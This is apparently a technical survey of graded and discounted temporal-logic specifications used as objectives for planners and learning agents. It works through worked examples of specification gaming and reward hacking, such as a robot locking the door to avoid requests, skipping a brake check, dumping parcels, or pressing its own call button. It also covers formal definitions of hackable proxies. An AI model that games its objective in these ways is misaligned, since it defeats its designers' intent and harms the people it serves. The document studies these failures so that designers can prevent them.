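Near-optimal search works for a richer logic if the system is known and has no probabilities. Nakagawa and Hasuo's 2014 method allows undiscounted operators, which in general rule out a PAC guarantee. It has a complete description of the system, so it doesn't have to infer from samples whether a leak exists.

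Nakagawa and Hasuo point out that repeated threshold checks are enough for formulas without quality operators. A planner checks whether some trace scores above 1/2, then above 1/4 or 3/4 depending on the result, and so on. Seven checks locate the best value to within 0.01. This method doesn't work for formulas with averages, so their main algorithm builds an automaton that gives each trace a number instead of accepting or rejecting it, then searches for the lasso with the highest number.

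### What the guarantee gives up

Discounting makes a formula learnable because violations after the horizon barely affect the score. In the leak example, a designer can give later steps more weight by choosing a discount factor closer to 1, but the learner then needs more data. The table shows this trade-off for ε = 0.01. Its third column gives the number of tries per action that is enough to detect, with 99% probability, any leak that lowers the score by more than ε.

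| λ | Horizon T | Tries per action | Value of an action with leak 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 44 | 4,100 | 0.991 |
| 0.99 | 459 | 45,000 | 0.910 |
| 0.999 | 4,603 | 455,000 | 0.500 |

With λ = 0.9, a learner meets its guarantee if it returns the action that has a 0.001 probability of leaving the safe state at each step, because that action's value of 0.991 is within 0.01 of the best value. But a robot that keeps taking this action is certain to leave the safe state eventually.

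With λ = 0.999 the same leak halves the value, so the learner has to avoid it. A leak of one in a million would still pass, with a value of 0.999. For a leak that small to halve the value, the designer would need a λ of about 0.999999. The horizon would then be about 4.6 million steps, and the learner would have to try each action about 456 million times.

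## Which satisfying behaviours stay tied, and what happens to vacuous ones?

Different behaviours can share the highest value of a graded formula, so a learner that finds an exactly optimal policy may have had many to choose from. Lower values can have ties too. An LTL[F] formula has only finitely many values for infinitely many traces, so at least one value belongs to infinitely many traces. Discounted formulas can take infinitely many values, but F_0.9 d still gives 0.81 to every trace on which the first delivery comes at step 2, whether the robot then returns to its dock, blocks the corridor or carries the parcel off again.

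### Best steps, worst steps and averages

"Eventually" takes its value from the best step and "always" from the worst, so changes at other steps often make no difference. Suppose a guard robot should keep checking a gate, and the specification is G F_0.9 p, where p is true at each step when the robot checks. On one trace, the robot misses the first ten steps and then checks at every step. On another, it repeatedly misses ten steps and then checks once, forever. The longest wait is ten steps on both traces, so both score 0.9^10 ≈ 0.35. After the first gap, checking more often can't raise the robot's score, and letting later gaps grow to ten steps doesn't lower it.

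The minimum in "and" and the maximum in "or" have the same effect. If the robot charges after it delivers, delivering earlier can't raise the value of F_0.9 d ∧ F_0.9 c, and charging earlier can't raise the value of F_0.9 d ∨ F_0.9 c unless the robot then charges before it delivers.

Policies can also tie in expected value when their risks are very different. Almagor and Kupferman give the example of a server that sends four messages over a channel that may be noisy. An encoded message scores 3/4 whatever happens. An unencoded one scores 1 if the channel is quiet and 0 if it is noisy, and the formula averages the four scores. If each message meets noise with probability 1/4, three quite different controllers tie:

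| Messages encoded | Expected value | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.75 | 0 |
| two | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| all four | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The designer can break this tie by also requiring a minimum value with probability 1. A minimum of 1/3 rules out the controller that encodes nothing, and a minimum of 3/4 leaves only the one that encodes everything.

### Adding values up over time

A logic can also add up the values of all the steps. Mandrali (2012) introduced such a logic, and Mandrali and Rahonis (2014), in *On weighted first-order logics with discounting*, give its full semantics. A true proposition has the value 0 and a false one has the value −∞. The designer can write any non-negative number into a formula as a weight. The discount factor may depend on which propositions hold at each step, but with a single factor λ the main rules are:

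- V_i(φ ∨ ψ) = max( V_i(φ), V_i(ψ) )
- V_i(φ ∧ ψ) = V_i(φ) + V_i(ψ)
- V_i(F φ) = sup over k ≥ 0 of λ^k · V_{i+k}(φ)
- V_i(G φ) = V_i(φ) + λ · V_{i+1}(φ) + λ² · V_{i+2}(φ) + …

"Eventually" still scores a behaviour by its best step. The formula F (1 ∧ d), where 1 is a weight, has the value λ^n if the first delivery comes at step n, so behaviours with the same first delivery step stay tied whatever happens afterwards. Without the weight, F d is 0 no matter when the delivery comes, because discounting 0 leaves it at 0.

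Mandrali and Rahonis point out that formulas without weights keep their Boolean meaning in this logic, with 0 for true and −∞ for false. Almagor and colleagues object that the logic cannot express ordinary eventualities because it discounts all of them, but this applies only to weighted formulas, which have no undiscounted "eventually".

The logic breaks ties through its "always" operator, G. For the guard robot, the formula G ((1 ∧ p) ∨ 0) adds λ^i for every step i with a check, which gives the discounted sum of a reward of 1 per check. The table compares this score with other scores for four traces, with λ = 0.9. The last column gives the long-run share of steps with a check.

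| Steps with a check | G F p | G F_0.9 p | Discounted sum | Long-run average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| every step from 10 on | true | 0.35 | 3.49 | 1 |
| 10, 21, 32, … | true | 0.35 | 0.51 | 0.09 |
| 0, 3, 6, … | true | 0.81 | 3.69 | 0.33 |
| 0 to 4, then never | false | 0 | 4.10 | 0 |

The sum separates the first two traces, which tie under G F_0.9 p. It also ranks the last trace highest, because five early checks add up to more than a check at every third step forever. The designer can prevent this trade-off by adding the unweighted requirement G F p. Its value is −∞ on the last trace, which no finite total can offset.

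A high score on one weighted requirement can still make up for a low score on another. Under F (1 ∧ d) ∧ F (1 ∧ c), delivering immediately and charging at step 20 scores 1 + 0.12 = 1.12, while doing both at step 6 scores 0.53 + 0.53 = 1.06. Discounted LTL takes the minimum instead of the sum, so it ranks the second behaviour higher, at 0.53 against 0.12.

Sums also create new ties. With λ = 0.5, a robot that checks the gate only at step 0 scores 1. A robot that checks at every step except step 0 also scores 1, because 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 1. Similar ties exist for every larger λ. For λ below 0.5, any two traces that differ in p get different totals, because each step has more weight than all later steps together. With λ = 0.4, a check at step 0 adds 1, while checks at every later step add only 0.67 in total. The robot would therefore score higher by giving up all future checks for one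 immediate check, which few designers would want.

Later versions of the logic leave open how to combine the values of the steps. Mandrali (2023), in *Describing weighted safety with weighted LTL over product ω-valuation monoids*, recalls that a maximum suits peak energy consumption and a long-run average suits response times. A maximum depends only on the peak value. No finite number of steps can change a long-run average, so a guard robot that neglects the gate for a million steps and then checks it constantly still gets 1.

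### Properties that the formula does not mention

Two traces that agree at every step on all the propositions in a formula tie whichever operators the formula uses, as happened with the dumped parcel when the formula left out u. Mandrali's logic can separate such traces, but only if the designer makes the discount factor depend on propositions that the formula leaves out.

A graded formula can still affect the ranking of behaviours by a property it doesn't mention, if that property is correlated with one it does mention. Suppose the robot can reach the door in two steps across a flower bed or in four steps around it. The two routes tie under F d. Under F_0.9 d, they score 0.81 and 0.66, so the robot should cross the flower bed, even though the formula doesn't mention flowers. If the route around the bed were shorter, it would score higher under the same formula, and the robot should avoid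 the flowers.

### When the best service is no service

The Boolean formula G (req → F grant) is true both for a system that grants every request and for one that satisfies it vacuously by preventing requests from arriving, for example by locking the door. Grading can break this tie the wrong way by scoring the vacuous system higher.

The formula G (req → F_0.9 grant) discounts the wait for a grant. A step without a request still has the value 1, but a step with a request has the value 0.9^n if the next grant comes n steps later. A system that grants every request after two steps therefore scores 0.81, while a system that prevents every request scores 1. The designer added the discount to reward quick grants, but it also lets the system raise its score by preventing requests.

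The preference is stronger when service times vary. Suppose each request has a 0.9 chance of a grant after two steps and a 0.1 chance of a grant after ten. The expected value is about 0.76 with one request and about 0.40 with 20 independent requests, because a single slow grant determines the score of the whole trace and extra requests can't raise it.

Designers often write specifications of the form "if the environment behaves as assumed, the system behaves as required". A system may be able to satisfy such a specification vacuously by making the assumption fail. *Coverability* (2018) gives an example in which the environment sends 1 or 2 and the system outputs *a*, *b* or *c*. The specification assumes that the environment sends a 2 after every *a* and eventually sends a 1. If the environment does both, the system must output *b* infinitely often. But if the system always outputs *a*, the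 environment can't send a 1 without breaking the other part of the assumption. The assumption therefore fails, and the system satisfies the specification without ever outputting *b*.

*Coverability* remedies this by requiring the system to vary its outputs enough that the environment can meet its assumption. In the example, after two 2s in a row, the system has to output b or c, which allows the environment to send its 1.

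Almagor and Kupferman call it an "annoying phenomenon" when a system meets its specification by making the assumption fail. They suggest using LTL[F] to give a higher value to systems that cooperate with their environment.

### Capping the score of a trace without requests

One of Almagor and Kupferman's example formulas penalises vacuity by taking the conjunction of a grant requirement and ¬∇_{3/4} G ¬req, where ∇_{3/4} multiplies a value by 3/4. If no request ever arrives, G ¬req has the value 1, so the second conjunct has the value 1 − 3/4 = 1/4 and the trace can score at most 1/4. If there is at least one request, the second conjunct has the value 1 and doesn't affect the score.

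Here is the same repair for the discounted formula, with a cap of 0.5:

G (req → F_0.9 grant) ∧ ¬∇_{1/2} G ¬req

| Behaviour | Boolean | Discounted | Discounted, with cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| grants every request at once | true | 1 | 1 |
| grants after 2 steps | true | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| grants after 6 steps | true | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| grants after 7 steps | true | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| prevents all requests | true | 1 | 0.50 |

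Serving requests scores higher than preventing them for delays of up to six steps. From seven steps on, preventing them scores higher again. With Almagor and Kupferman's cap of 1/4, serving scores higher for delays of up to 13 steps, and with a cap of 0.01, for delays of up to 43. With a cap of 0, serving scores higher at any delay, but a system that happens to receive no requests then scores 0, the same as one that leaves a request unanswered forever.

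One request is enough to remove the cap, so the repair changes the best number of clients to serve from zero to one. In the example with varying service times, serving all 20 clients scores 0.40 on average, locking the door without serving anyone scores 0.50, and serving one client before locking it scores 0.76.

The designer could replace G ¬req with ¬G F req, which applies the cap unless requests keep arriving forever. The system then has to let clients in from time to time, but it can still keep their number low.

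Under the cap, the system can also raise its score by causing requests. On a day when nobody calls, a robot that waits scores 0.5. If it presses its own call button and grants the request two steps later, it scores 0.81. The proposition req is true whether a client or the robot pressed the button.

The designer can penalise the act of preventing requests instead of their absence. If the proposition *blocked* is true whenever the system locks the door, adding ¬∇_{1/2} F *blocked* caps the score of a system that ever locks it. A robot on a quiet day then keeps its score of 1 and gains nothing by pressing the button. But the designer has to list the ways of preventing requests, because a robot that keeps clients away by parking in front of the door never makes *blocked* true.

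Another approach is to leave traces without requests out of the average, so that they can't raise the score. Almagor and Kupferman show how to maximise the expected value of a formula given that an assumption about the inputs holds, such as F req. Their algorithm sends a run back to the start once the assumption has no chance of holding, which redistributes that run's probability among the runs that satisfy the assumption.

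The system may still gain by choosing its clients. In one extension of the method, the probabilities of the inputs can depend on the system's earlier outputs. Suppose a single client comes, equally likely to have an easy request that takes two steps or a hard one that takes ten. A system that serves either has an expected value of 0.58. A system that drives away clients with hard requests has an expected value of 0.81, given that a request arrives.

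### Inputs on which nobody could succeed

Some inputs make success impossible for any system, and a designer may want to excuse failure on those inputs alone. Almagor and Kupferman (2020), in *Good-Enough Synthesis*, call an input sequence hopeful if at least one output sequence would satisfy the specification together with it. A good-enough system has to satisfy the specification on every hopeful input sequence and may do anything on the others. In logical form, the system must satisfy

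(∃O. ψ) → ψ,

where ∃O. ψ means "some sequence of outputs would make ψ true on these inputs".

The first example, G F (req ∧ grant) ∧ G F (¬req ∧ ¬grant), requires infinitely many steps with both a request and a grant, and infinitely many with neither. No system can guarantee this, since requests may never arrive or may never pause. But a system that grants exactly when there is a request satisfies the formula on every hopeful input sequence. So the designer can require granted requests, which rules out vacuous satisfaction, without requiring the impossible when no requests arrive.

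This doesn't help if the system can influence its inputs. A robot that locks the door receives an input sequence without requests. That sequence is hopeless for the formula, so the robot is not penalised for failing to satisfy it. To reduce the value of such "satisfaction by hopelessness", Almagor and Kupferman let the designer replace ψ ∨ ∀O. ¬ψ, an equivalent form of the implication, with ψ ∨ ∇_λ ∀O. ¬ψ, where λ is now a scaling constant. With λ = 1/2 and a Boolean ψ, a hopeless input sequence scores 0.5, as a trace without requests did under the cap.

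With graded specifications, an input sequence is v-hopeful if some output sequence would give the formula a value of at least v. Almagor and Kupferman illustrate this with a car that should accelerate for two steps after seeing a safe stretch of road and brake for two steps after seeing an obstacle. Completing only the first of the two steps scores 2/3 for accelerating and 3/4 for braking. If a safe stretch comes one step after an obstacle, the car can't complete both manoeuvres, and the best possible score is 3/4. A good-enough car has to score 3/4 on such roads and 1 on roads where safe stretches and obstacles are far enough apart.

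Lowering the target can make the problem harder. A system that has to score at least v on every v-hopeful input sequence may succeed for v = 1 and fail for v = 1/2, because more input sequences are 1/2-hopeful and the system has to score at least 1/2 on all of them.

If no system can always get the best possible score, the designer needs a way to weigh the score achieved, G, against the best score possible on the same inputs, A. (G is a number here, not the operator "always".) Almagor and Kupferman propose three functions:

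| Inputs and behaviour | Implication, max(1 − A, G) | Difference, 1 − (A − G) | Ratio, G/A |
|---|---|---|---|
| easy inputs, good result (A = 1, G = 0.8) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| hard inputs, best result (A = 0.2, G = 0.2) | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| hard inputs, no effort (A = 0.2, G = 0) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |

The implication brings back a large tie. G can't exceed A, so whenever A is at most 1/2, the implication has the value 1 − A whatever the system does. Almagor and Kupferman recommend the implication for cases such as a server with very frequent power failures, where they think staying shut down is better than repeatedly reconnecting. It gives the idle server a high score, but if A is at most 1/2, a server that keeps reconnecting gets the same score.

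The ratio distinguishes effort from idleness even on hard inputs. Almagor and Kupferman's example for the difference and the ratio is a lift whose score depends on its slowest response to a request. Getting the best possible score often requires knowing which buttons people will press later, so the ratio compares the lift with a controller that knows the future, like the "competitive ratio" used to study online algorithms. The ratio needs a separate rule for hopeless inputs, where G and A are both 0. The implication and the difference both give such inputs a score of 1, so a system that can make its own inputs hopeless can score 1 by doing so.

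All these versions of good-enough synthesis are 2EXPTIME-complete, like ordinary LTL synthesis. Almagor and Kupferman acknowledge the drawback that users can't tell from the guarantee whether the system satisfied the specification or the inputs made that impossible. They propose adding a monitor that raises a green flag once the system is certain to satisfy the specification whatever inputs follow, and a red flag once the inputs have made satisfaction impossible.

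They also let the designer split a Boolean specification into a strong part, which the system must satisfy on all inputs, and a weak part, which it must satisfy only on hopeful ones. For the robot with the door, G ¬blocked could go into the strong part and the service requirement into the weak part. Locking the door would then violate the specification, even though it leaves the robot with no requests to serve.

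## What new preferences does grading create, and can they be exploited?

A graded formula ranks behaviours that the Boolean formula leaves tied, and it can reverse the Boolean order. The operators and the discount factor produce many of these rankings without the designer intending them. The higher score for preventing requests was one example. A learner that maximises the score will also act on others, involving late violations, risky shortcuts, impossible goals and properties that the formula leaves out.

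### When a violation outranks a satisfaction

Suppose the parcel robot should deliver soon and never collide with anything. With c for a collision, the discounted formula is F_λ d ∧ G_λ ¬c. The robot can spend one step checking its brakes, or skip the check and have the brakes fail at step 30. The example is invented, but its scores follow from the definitions, with λ = 0.9:

| Behaviour | F d ∧ G ¬c | F_λ d ∧ G_λ ¬c | F_λ d ∧ G ¬c |
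|---|---|---|---|
| skips the check, delivers at step 2, collides at step 30 | false | min(0.81, 0.96) = 0.81 | 0 |
| checks, delivers at step 3, never collides | true | min(0.73, 1) = 0.73 | 0.73 |

With both operators discounted, the robot scores higher by skipping the brake check. Its collision does not lower the score, because "and" takes the minimum of the delivery score, 0.81, and the safety score, 0.96. If the robot delivers at step 2, any collision from step 16 on leaves the score unchanged. A collision between steps 13 and 15 lowers the score, but by less than the brake check does.

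Neither operator causes this reversal alone. Under F_λ d, traces without a delivery score 0 and all others score more. Under G_λ ¬c, traces without a collision score 1 and all others score less. When the two are combined, no score separates satisfying traces from violating ones. A satisfying trace can score just above 0 if the delivery is late enough, and a violating trace can score almost 1. Nesting has a similar effect, which is why a violating trace scored higher than a satisfying one under F_λ1 G_λ2 p. Geometric LTL multiplies the two values instead of taking the minimum, but the robot still scores higher without the check (0.78) than with it (0.73).

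A discount factor closer to 1 postpones the problem. With λ = 0.99, the collision at step 30 lowers the score to 0.26, while the careful robot scores 0.97. But skipping the check gives the higher score again if the collision comes at step 350 or later.

Leaving "always" undiscounted is a more reliable repair, as the last column of the table shows. Every trace with a collision then scores 0. But this loses the PAC guarantee, which Alur and colleagues prove only for formulas in which every temporal operator discounts.

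The repair also applies only to the ranking of individual traces. A policy's score is still an average over traces, so if skipping the check leads to a collision in only 5% of runs, the robot scores 0.95 · 0.81 ≈ 0.77 by skipping it, which is higher than the 0.73 it scores by checking.

### Speed against reliability

The same trade-off appears with a single discounted operator. One policy delivers at step 2 with probability 0.8 and otherwise never delivers, while another always delivers at step 6. The second has the higher satisfaction probability, but under F_0.9 d the first has the higher expected value, 0.8 · 0.81 = 0.648 against 0.531. The two expected values are equal when the discount factor λ satisfies λ⁴ = 0.8, so the second policy scores higher when λ is above about 0.946.

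In general, saving k steps makes up for multiplying the success probability by λ^k. The table gives the largest risk of failure that a policy can take on, compared with certain success, before the time saved no longer compensates for it:

| Steps saved | λ = 0.9 | λ = 0.99 | λ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 34% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| 20 | 88% | 18% | 2.0% |
| 200 | over 99.9% | 87% | 18% |

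Some of these trades may be sensible for parcels. But no discount factor below 1 rules out large risks in every environment, because the reliable route may be long enough to make almost any gamble worthwhile.

A related gamble arises when agents learn LTL formulas from automaton rewards. A common scheme gives a reward of 1 whenever the automaton is in an accepting state, and discounts every step by a factor γ. Voloshin, Verma and Yue (2023), in *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay*, show what can go wrong with a choice between two actions. Action A leads to a loop that visits an accepting state every second step. Action B leads with probability α to a loop in which every step is accepting, and otherwise to a dead end. The formula requires infinitely many visits, so A satisfies it with probability 1 and B with probability α. Counting from the first visit, the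 expected returns are:

- A: 1 + γ² + γ⁴ + … = 1/(1 − γ²)
- B: α · (1 + γ + γ² + …) = α/(1 − γ)

B therefore has the higher return exactly when α > 1/(1 + γ). Voloshin and colleagues give the condition as α > 1/2 for any γ, but that is only the limit as γ approaches 1. With γ = 0.9, α must be above 0.526.

Here a discount factor closer to 1 makes the gamble more attractive, the opposite of its effect on F_λ d. B needs a success probability above 0.67 when γ = 0.5, but only above 0.503 when γ = 0.99. A higher γ gives more weight to the long run, in which B's loop earns twice as much per step as A's. In a version of the example by Jackermeier and Abate, B succeeds with probability 0.99 and has the higher return for every γ above about 0.01.

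B would not score higher than A under discounted LTL. Let a mark the accepting states, and suppose the starting state isn't one of them. The longest wait for a is then one step on either loop, so G F_0.9 a gives A a value of 0.9 and B an expected value of 0.9α. The preference for frequent visits comes from adding up rewards, not from either LTL formula.

### Eventual discounting

Voloshin and colleagues respond by discounting visits instead of steps. The first visit to an accepting state earns 1, the second γ, the third γ², and so on, however many steps lie between them. Every satisfying trace has infinitely many visits, so it earns 1/(1 − γ). Action A now has a return of 1/(1 − γ) and B has a return of α/(1 − γ), so A's is higher whenever α is below 1.

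The return still isn't quite the satisfaction probability, because a failing trace also earns something for its visits. If we multiply all returns by 1 − γ, so that success is worth 1, a failing trace with k visits is worth 1 − γ^k. This is at most k · log(1/γ), where log is the natural logarithm. Let O_π be the expected number of visits on the failing traces of policy π, and let O be the least upper bound of O_π over all policies. Voloshin and colleagues prove that the policy with the highest return falls short of the best satisfaction probability by at most

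2 · log(1/γ) · O.

If O is 10, for example, the shortfall is at most 0.20 with γ = 0.99 and 0.02 with γ = 0.999.

The bound is useless if O is infinite, which happens if some policies can visit accepting states arbitrarily many times before failing. In a finite MDP, considering only deterministic policies is enough, and O is then finite. But its size depends on transition probabilities that the learner doesn't know. If an action has a one-in-a-million chance at each step of ending the visits for good, O can be about a million. Keeping the shortfall below 0.01 would then require γ to be about 0.999999995. The bound therefore doesn't provide the PAC guarantee that LTL lacks, as Voloshin and colleagues acknowledge.

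Eventual discounting again gives prompt and slow deliveries the same score, so Jackermeier and Abate discount every step instead. They note that for F a their objective corresponds exactly to the discounted formula F_γ a. The automaton stays in its accepting state once a has occurred, so a trace that reaches a at step n receives γ^n/(1 − γ). Maximising their objective therefore means taking the same risks for the same savings in time as in the table above.

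### Partial credit for impossible goals

With λ = 0.9, an agent can score 0.48 on the discounted version of G p ∧ F ¬p by waiting 7 steps before making p false, although no trace satisfies the Boolean formula. Raising λ to 0.99 lengthens the best wait to 69 steps but doesn't reduce the score.

A long specification can easily contain a contradiction, especially if several people write its parts. The contradiction is easy to notice with a Boolean objective, because every policy satisfies the specification with probability 0. But if the objective is discounted, the designer sees a best score of 0.48, which could equally belong to a difficult but achievable task.

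The contradiction can also remove the incentive to pursue a reachable goal. In (G p ∧ F ¬p) ∨ F d, the bracketed part is never true, so the whole formula is equivalent to F d in Boolean logic. If we discount every operator with λ = 0.9, the bracketed part can score 0.48, while a delivery at step 8 scores 0.43. A robot that needs at least eight steps to deliver then has no reason to do so.

Logically consistent requirements may conflict in a particular environment. Suppose the direct route to the door runs through a barrier, so the robot collides at the same step as it delivers. Under F_0.9 d ∧ G_0.9 ¬c, breaking through at step 2 scores 0.19, while waiting in front of the barrier and breaking through at step 7 scores 0.48. An eight-step detour without a collision scores only 0.43, so the best policy is to wait and then collide. These figures are again calculated from the definitions, but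 Alur and colleagues describe the same pattern for F_λ p ∧ G_λ q. When the two goals compete, the optimal policy stays in states where q holds for the first log 0.5 / log λ steps, then tries to reach p as soon as possible.

Removing the discount from one operator helps only if it is the right operator. G p ∧ F_λ ¬p scores 0 on every trace, as a contradiction should, but G_λ p ∧ F ¬p, the specification of the robot at its dock, can still score arbitrarily close to 1. It is safer to check first whether the Boolean formula can be satisfied at all and, if a model of the environment exists, whether it can be satisfied in that environment.

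Partial credit is useful when every policy eventually fails, because it gives higher scores to those that fail later. Alur and colleagues consider this a desirable property of discounted LTL, but warn that balancing competing goals can make strategies more complex.

### Scoring speed but not care

The dumped parcel shows a different problem. F_0.9 d ranks every trace with a delivery above every trace without one, so it never reverses the Boolean order of traces. It does reverse the designer's preference between a prompt delivery and a dump. To compare them, suppose the designer could put numbers on the outcomes:

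| Behaviour | Designer's value | F d | F_0.9 d |
|---|---|---|---|
| P (prompt, upright) | 1 | 1 | 0.81 |
| S (slow, upright) | 0.8 | 1 | 0.35 |
| D (dumped early) | 0.2 | 1 | 0.90 |
| never delivers | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A learner might start with S, improve to P and then find D. Its score would rise from 0.35 to 0.81 to 0.90, while the designer's value would rise from 0.8 to 1 and then fall to 0.2.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal account of such failures. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the expected returns of a policy π under two reward functions R₁ and R₂. The pair is hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

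J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Otherwise the pair is unhackable, which means that if R₁ is the true reward and R₂ the proxy, raising the proxy return can never lower the true return. Either function may still give different returns to policies that the other scores equally.

A simplification is a stricter relation. R₂ is a simplification of R₁ if, for all policies π and π′ in the set,

- J₁(π) < J₁(π′) implies J₂(π) ≤ J₂(π′), and
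- J₁(π) = J₁(π′) implies J₂(π) = J₂(π′),

and R₂ ties at least one pair of policies that R₁ separates. R₁ is then called a refinement of R₂. A simplification can merge ranks, but it can't reverse them or break ties.

For policies that always produce one of the four behaviours in the table, the Boolean formula F d is a simplification of both the designer's values and the discounted formula F_0.9 d. The designer's values and F_0.9 d therefore both refine F d, but they break its ties in conflicting ways, so they are a hackable pair. Skalse and colleagues point out that two simplifications of the same reward function are never hackable with respect to each other, whereas two refinements can be.

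The Boolean formula ignores differences between deliveries, but this is harmless here because the designer prefers even the worst delivery to none. If the designer would rather keep the parcel than have it dumped, F d also reverses the preference. In general, among policies whose outcomes are certain, a Boolean formula reverses no preferences as long as every satisfying behaviour is at least as good as every violating one.

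Skalse and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot for which cleaning the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen is worth 1 each. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, but one that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. Their rule of thumb is that a proxy can omit details that together matter less than any detail it includes.

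By this rule, F d can omit both speed and care, because together they matter less to the designer than whether the parcel arrives. F_0.9 d includes speed but omits care, even though the designer values an upright parcel more than a saved step. Adding a minor preference to a score can therefore do harm while a major one is missing. The amount of harm depends on the environment, since dumping the parcel scores no higher than putting it down if both take the same time.

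### Once policies can gamble

When policies may act at random, the Boolean formula can reverse the designer's preferences as well as ignore some of them. Suppose one robot always dumps the parcel, while another delivers it promptly and upright with probability 0.6 and otherwise never delivers. F d scores them 1 and 0.6, but the designer values them at 0.2 and 0.6.

We can find such reversals systematically. To the designer, a guaranteed dump is worth as much as a 20% chance of P and an 80% chance of no delivery. Under F d, it is worth as much as a 100% chance of P. If the chance of P is anywhere between 20% and 100%, with no delivery otherwise, the designer prefers the gamble to the dump, but the formula ranks the gamble lower. Such reversals are impossible only if the two percentages are equal for every policy, in which case both objectives rank all policies identically.

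Skalse and colleagues make this argument for policies that can depend on the past. It uses only expected values, so it applies to satisfaction probabilities and graded formulas as well as rewards. Their main theorem extends the result to policies that depend only on the current state, provided the set of policies considered contains an open set, roughly a policy together with all policies whose action probabilities differ slightly from it. On such a set, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. The sets of nearly optimal and nearly deterministic policies also contain open sets, so restricting attention to them doesn't avoid the problem.

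The repaired parcel formula, which counted a parcel on its side as half an upright one, is therefore hackable unless its constants are exactly right. It scores D at 0.45 and P at 0.81, so a dump scores the same as a 56% chance of a prompt delivery. A designer who thinks a dump is worth a 20% chance, or even a 55% chance, will rank some gambles differently from the formula. The theorem applies to uniformly discounted formulas even though Alur and colleagues present logical specifications as a way to avoid the mistakes in hand-written rewards that lead to reward hacking. Their construction turns these formulas into reward machines, which the theorem covers once the machine's state is part of the environment.

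Finite sets of policies are an exception. Skalse and colleagues state that these sets always allow an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward, provided at least two policies differ in how often they visit states and take actions. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this condition to require that the visit counts not all lie on one line. With only P and S to choose from, a proxy can only rank them as the designer does, reverse them or tie them, so no such proxy exists. Skalse adds in a later summary, *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, that the exception is unlikely to help much in practice because it essentially relies on changing the true reward by a tiny amount.

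Both the Boolean formula and its graded versions are therefore hackable in most cases, so the definition alone gives no reason to prefer either. But training under F d may end with P, S or D, because any robot that always delivers gets the maximum score. Only D is optimal among the three under F_0.9 d, and a stronger optimiser is more likely to find it.

This difference also appears when the definition is applied to just two policies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) does this in one of its proofs, comparing a reference policy with the policy that maximises the current proxy. If the reference policy always produces S, the best policy under F_0.9 d produces D, which scores higher than S but is worse for the designer, so the pair is hackable. Under F d no policy scores above the reference, so the pair is unhackable, although a learner could still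 end up with D by accident.

Skalse and colleagues say their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts a reversal even if the difference in true value is negligible or no learner would ever encounter the policies involved. They suggest ignoring differences below some ε, or measuring how many policies the proxy puts in the wrong order. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) adds that one can't tell from hackability whether the resulting policy is beneficial, harmful or catastrophic. Training experiments are needed to find out how often learners exploit graded formulas.

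### Scores that a designer can inspect

There is a good case for grading despite these problems, because designers often want promptness, which a Boolean objective ignores. Someone willing to give up some reliability for speed, as Jackermeier and Abate are, may see the preference for 0.648 over 0.531 as correct.

The weights are also explicit. Almagor and colleagues want users to state formally how much importance they give to qualities such as security, maintainability and running time. Others can then check the consequences. Each reversal above came from a short calculation with a formula and a discount factor, without training an agent. When a Boolean objective leaves the choice to the starting values or the random seed, there are no such numbers to examine.

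However, explicit numbers are not necessarily meaningful. Littman and colleagues argue that rewards work best when every outcome has a value in a common unit such as time, money or energy, and that it is hard to assign such a value to scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork. Their objection to reward functions applies equally to the constant that compares a dumped parcel with an upright one.

Model checking can automate part of the inspection. For the robot with the unchecked brakes, the designer can write

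F_λ d ∧ G_λ ¬c ∧ F c,

where the last "eventually" is undiscounted. This formula scores 0 on traces without a collision and has the same value as the original formula on the rest. Given a model of the robot, the threshold method of Almagor and colleagues can determine whether any trace scores above 0.73, the score of the careful robot, and return an example. Here it could return the trace with a delivery at step 2 and a collision at step 30, before any training takes place.

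The same search would not flag the dumped parcel, because trace D satisfies F d and so is not a violation. The designer would have to notice independently that the formula places no condition on how the parcel lands.

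## What have training experiments with graded scores found?

Adalat and Belardinelli trained agents with graded and Boolean rewards to compare the two in twelve standard environments, from small grid worlds to simulated walking. Their formulas are in LTL[F] on finite traces, because training episodes end, and the only quality operators are 1 − x, the minimum and the maximum. The grading comes from the labels, which give, for example, a number between 0 and 1 for how upright a pole is instead of recording only whether it is balanced.

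### Registers and a safety veto

Each formula is compiled into a quantitative reward monitor, a finite-state machine with registers that store numbers. Suppose the label *near* measures closeness to a door. The register for F near stores the highest value of the label so far, and the register for G near stores the lowest. If the label is 0.2, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 on four successive steps, the register for F near holds 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9, while the one for G near stays at 0.2. On a finite trace, F G near and G F near both equal the last value of the label, so their monitors need only the current value.

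At every step, the monitor multiplies the register's value by a weight the designer chose and outputs the result as a reward. If there are several formulas, their rewards are added together.

Safety requirements can override this sum. If the agent violates one, its reward at each step becomes a fixed number, zero or lower, for the rest of the episode. A car that runs a red light can't make up for it by driving well afterwards. However, the agent keeps the reward it collected before the violation, so a late violation lowers its score only a little. The designer also has to set the fixed number low enough. If the agent is losing 1 per step to time penalties and a violation replaces them with 0, breaking the rule improves its score.

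The learner sees the states of the environment and the monitor, but the printed definition leaves out the registers. The reward for F near depends on the best closeness so far, which neither state records, so the learner may get different rewards in situations that look the same to it.

### Twelve environments

Adalat and Belardinelli score each episode at its last step, using a separate completion measure hidden from the agent. They average this score over all training episodes, including the early ones in which the agent acts almost at random. A high average can therefore mean that the agent learned quickly, ended up with a good policy, or both.

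| Environment | Task | Hand-written reward | Boolean monitor | Graded monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | swing a two-link arm up to a target height | 99.1% | 4.8% | 94.8% |
| Pendulum | swing a pendulum up and hold it there | 74.4% | 45.0% | 72.1% |
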